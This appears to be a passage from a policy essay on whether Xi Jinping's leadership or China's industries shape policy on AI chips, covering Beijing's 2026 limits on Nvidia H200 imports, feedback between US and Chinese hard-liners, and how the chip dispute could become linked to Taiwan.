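Xi Jinping became China's leader later in 2012, and much of what has happened since counts against Kelly's view. Stevens (2025), in *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy, with Xi Jinping's Politics in Command*, argues that the Communist Party now directs every part of government, that Xi decides what the Party wants, and that other institutions help write and carry out policy but have no independent role. Stevens notes that in 2022 Xi filled the Party's top committee with six loyalists from earlier in his career.

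The government's treatment of technology companies supports this view. In November 2020, regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin. In 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). The Party has also punished senior officers, expelling two former defense ministers for corruption in 2024. In a cartelized system, companies and officers this powerful would probably have protected themselves better. China's technology companies and officers may still influence budgets and technical decisions.

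A strong leader does not rule out overexpansion, as Snyder's example of Napoleon shows. Stevens draws on a theory by the China scholar Steve Tsang, in which the Party puts its own survival first and nationalism second, and blames hostile foreigners for problems at home even when this damages trade with the West. A leadership like this can inflate threats without bargaining with anyone. It may also have a political bias if it fears losing power more than it fears the damage from a war.

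Stevens also compares China's position to that of imperial Germany, a rising power that faced the British navy. *My latest for Lowy on the Contemporary China Wilhelmine Germany Analogy* (Kelly, 2014) lists common objections to this comparison. China may have a more defensive military culture, it may have learned from Germany's mistakes, and nuclear weapons make a war like that of 1914 far less likely. The nuclear objection seems the most convincing, because it does not depend on Chinese leaders being unusually cautious or wise.

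The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss takes a position between Kelly's and Stevens's. In a seminar that APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy* summarizes, she said that local governments, industries and Party factions pursue their own interests, but most have no formal veto. These groups contest trade policy but not the Party's position on Taiwan, and local officials sometimes carry out export controls differently from what Beijing intended. Interest groups may therefore have a good deal of influence over chip policy and very little over a decision to go to war.

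Public opinion may limit China's leaders more than any industry does. Weiss found in surveys that most Chinese people support military spending and see the American presence in Asia as a threat. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, many social media users called on the army to shoot down her plane. The government often avoids suppressing such feelings because it fears a backlash. This resembles blowback, since leaders who encourage nationalism may later find it politically harder to compromise. Weiss also found that tough but vague threats give the government some room to back down.

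### Who won the argument over Nvidia's chips in Beijing?

China's restrictions on Nvidia's H200 chips show how its leadership handles a conflict between industries. AI companies wanted the chips, but Chinese chipmakers benefited from keeping them out. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to explain how many it needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000, while a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

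The companies could use the H200s only to train models and had to run finished models on Chinese chips, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026). This helped the AI companies somewhat and kept a large market for Chinese chipmakers. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training without giving up on self-sufficiency.

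Beijing narrowed even this limited opening. By November, about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That was three times the highest total under discussion in July.

These reports rely on unnamed sources, but they describe something closer to a compromise than a logroll. Officials divided the chip market between two industries, and neither is known to have supported an unrelated project in return. The AI companies did not get most of what they wanted, although they are among China's most successful businesses. This fits Weiss's description of groups that can argue over policy but cannot veto it.

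### How each country strengthens the other's hard-liners

American chip controls give Chinese advocates of self-reliance the argument that a supplier who has cut China off before can do it again. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that the controls have pushed companies such as Huawei to rebuild the chip supply chain inside China. China answered with restrictions on rare earths and other critical minerals, which gave Americans a similar reason to stop depending on China, though Weiss expects the search for other suppliers to take at least a decade.

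Chinese purchases can also help American opponents of trade. In November 2026 a House committee highlighted four Chinese companies in a report on approved chip sales. All four were on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Triolo had argued in 2025 that the leading Chinese AI developers were civilian companies with few or no military ties. The Pentagon's list made the sales much harder to defend, though it does not disprove Triolo's claim.

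The United States agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, but Beijing still kept most of the chips out. If American controls were the main cause of China's drive for self-reliance, loosening them should have weakened it. Chinese officials may have decided that they could no longer trust American suppliers. China had also wanted its own chip industry since long before the controls of October 2022, so it might have limited imports anyway.

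Stevens's account cannot settle this question because it treats American policy toward China as fixed. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each part of the feedback.

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| American controls strengthened Chinese advocates of self-reliance | Beijing limits imports and reserves work for Chinese chips | Good evidence of the policy, weaker evidence that the controls caused it |
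| American talk of dominance weakened Chinese advocates of restraint | A participant's remark at a meeting in Shanghai, and hostile replies to Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown | Thin |
| Chinese actions strengthened American opponents of chip sales | Congress moved to ban Blackwell sales soon after the report on Chinese buyers | Moderate, since a House committee had already backed a ban in January |
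| The feedback has made war more likely | Forecasts by critics of American policy | Speculative |

There is also little evidence so far that restraint by one country encourages restraint in the other. Washington and Beijing negotiated a licensing agreement for chips, but Nvidia's decision to stop shipments raised doubts about the agreement's future, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Amodei's proposal was not a fair test because it combined a slowdown with tighter limits on China. An American offer to slow down without requiring China to stay behind would be a better test.

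### From chips to Taiwan

The feedback would be most dangerous if it turned the dispute over chips into a dispute over Taiwan. Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to building AGI using chips from Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. An attack could cut those companies off from the chips even if China never captured a working factory. Triolo also fears that the United States or China might attack the other's data centers.

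This is a forecast, and the danger of fighting a nuclear power would still weigh heavily against an attack. But Weiss's distinction between trade and Taiwan helps explain why linking chips to Taiwan matters. While chips remain a trade question, Chinese companies that want American technology can argue for compromise, and foreign pressure may sometimes help them. On Taiwan, pressure tends to make Beijing less flexible, and Weiss thinks restraint by both sides is more promising. If Chinese leaders came to see American chip policy as part of the struggle over Taiwan, the companies with the most to gain from compromise would probably lose what influence they have.
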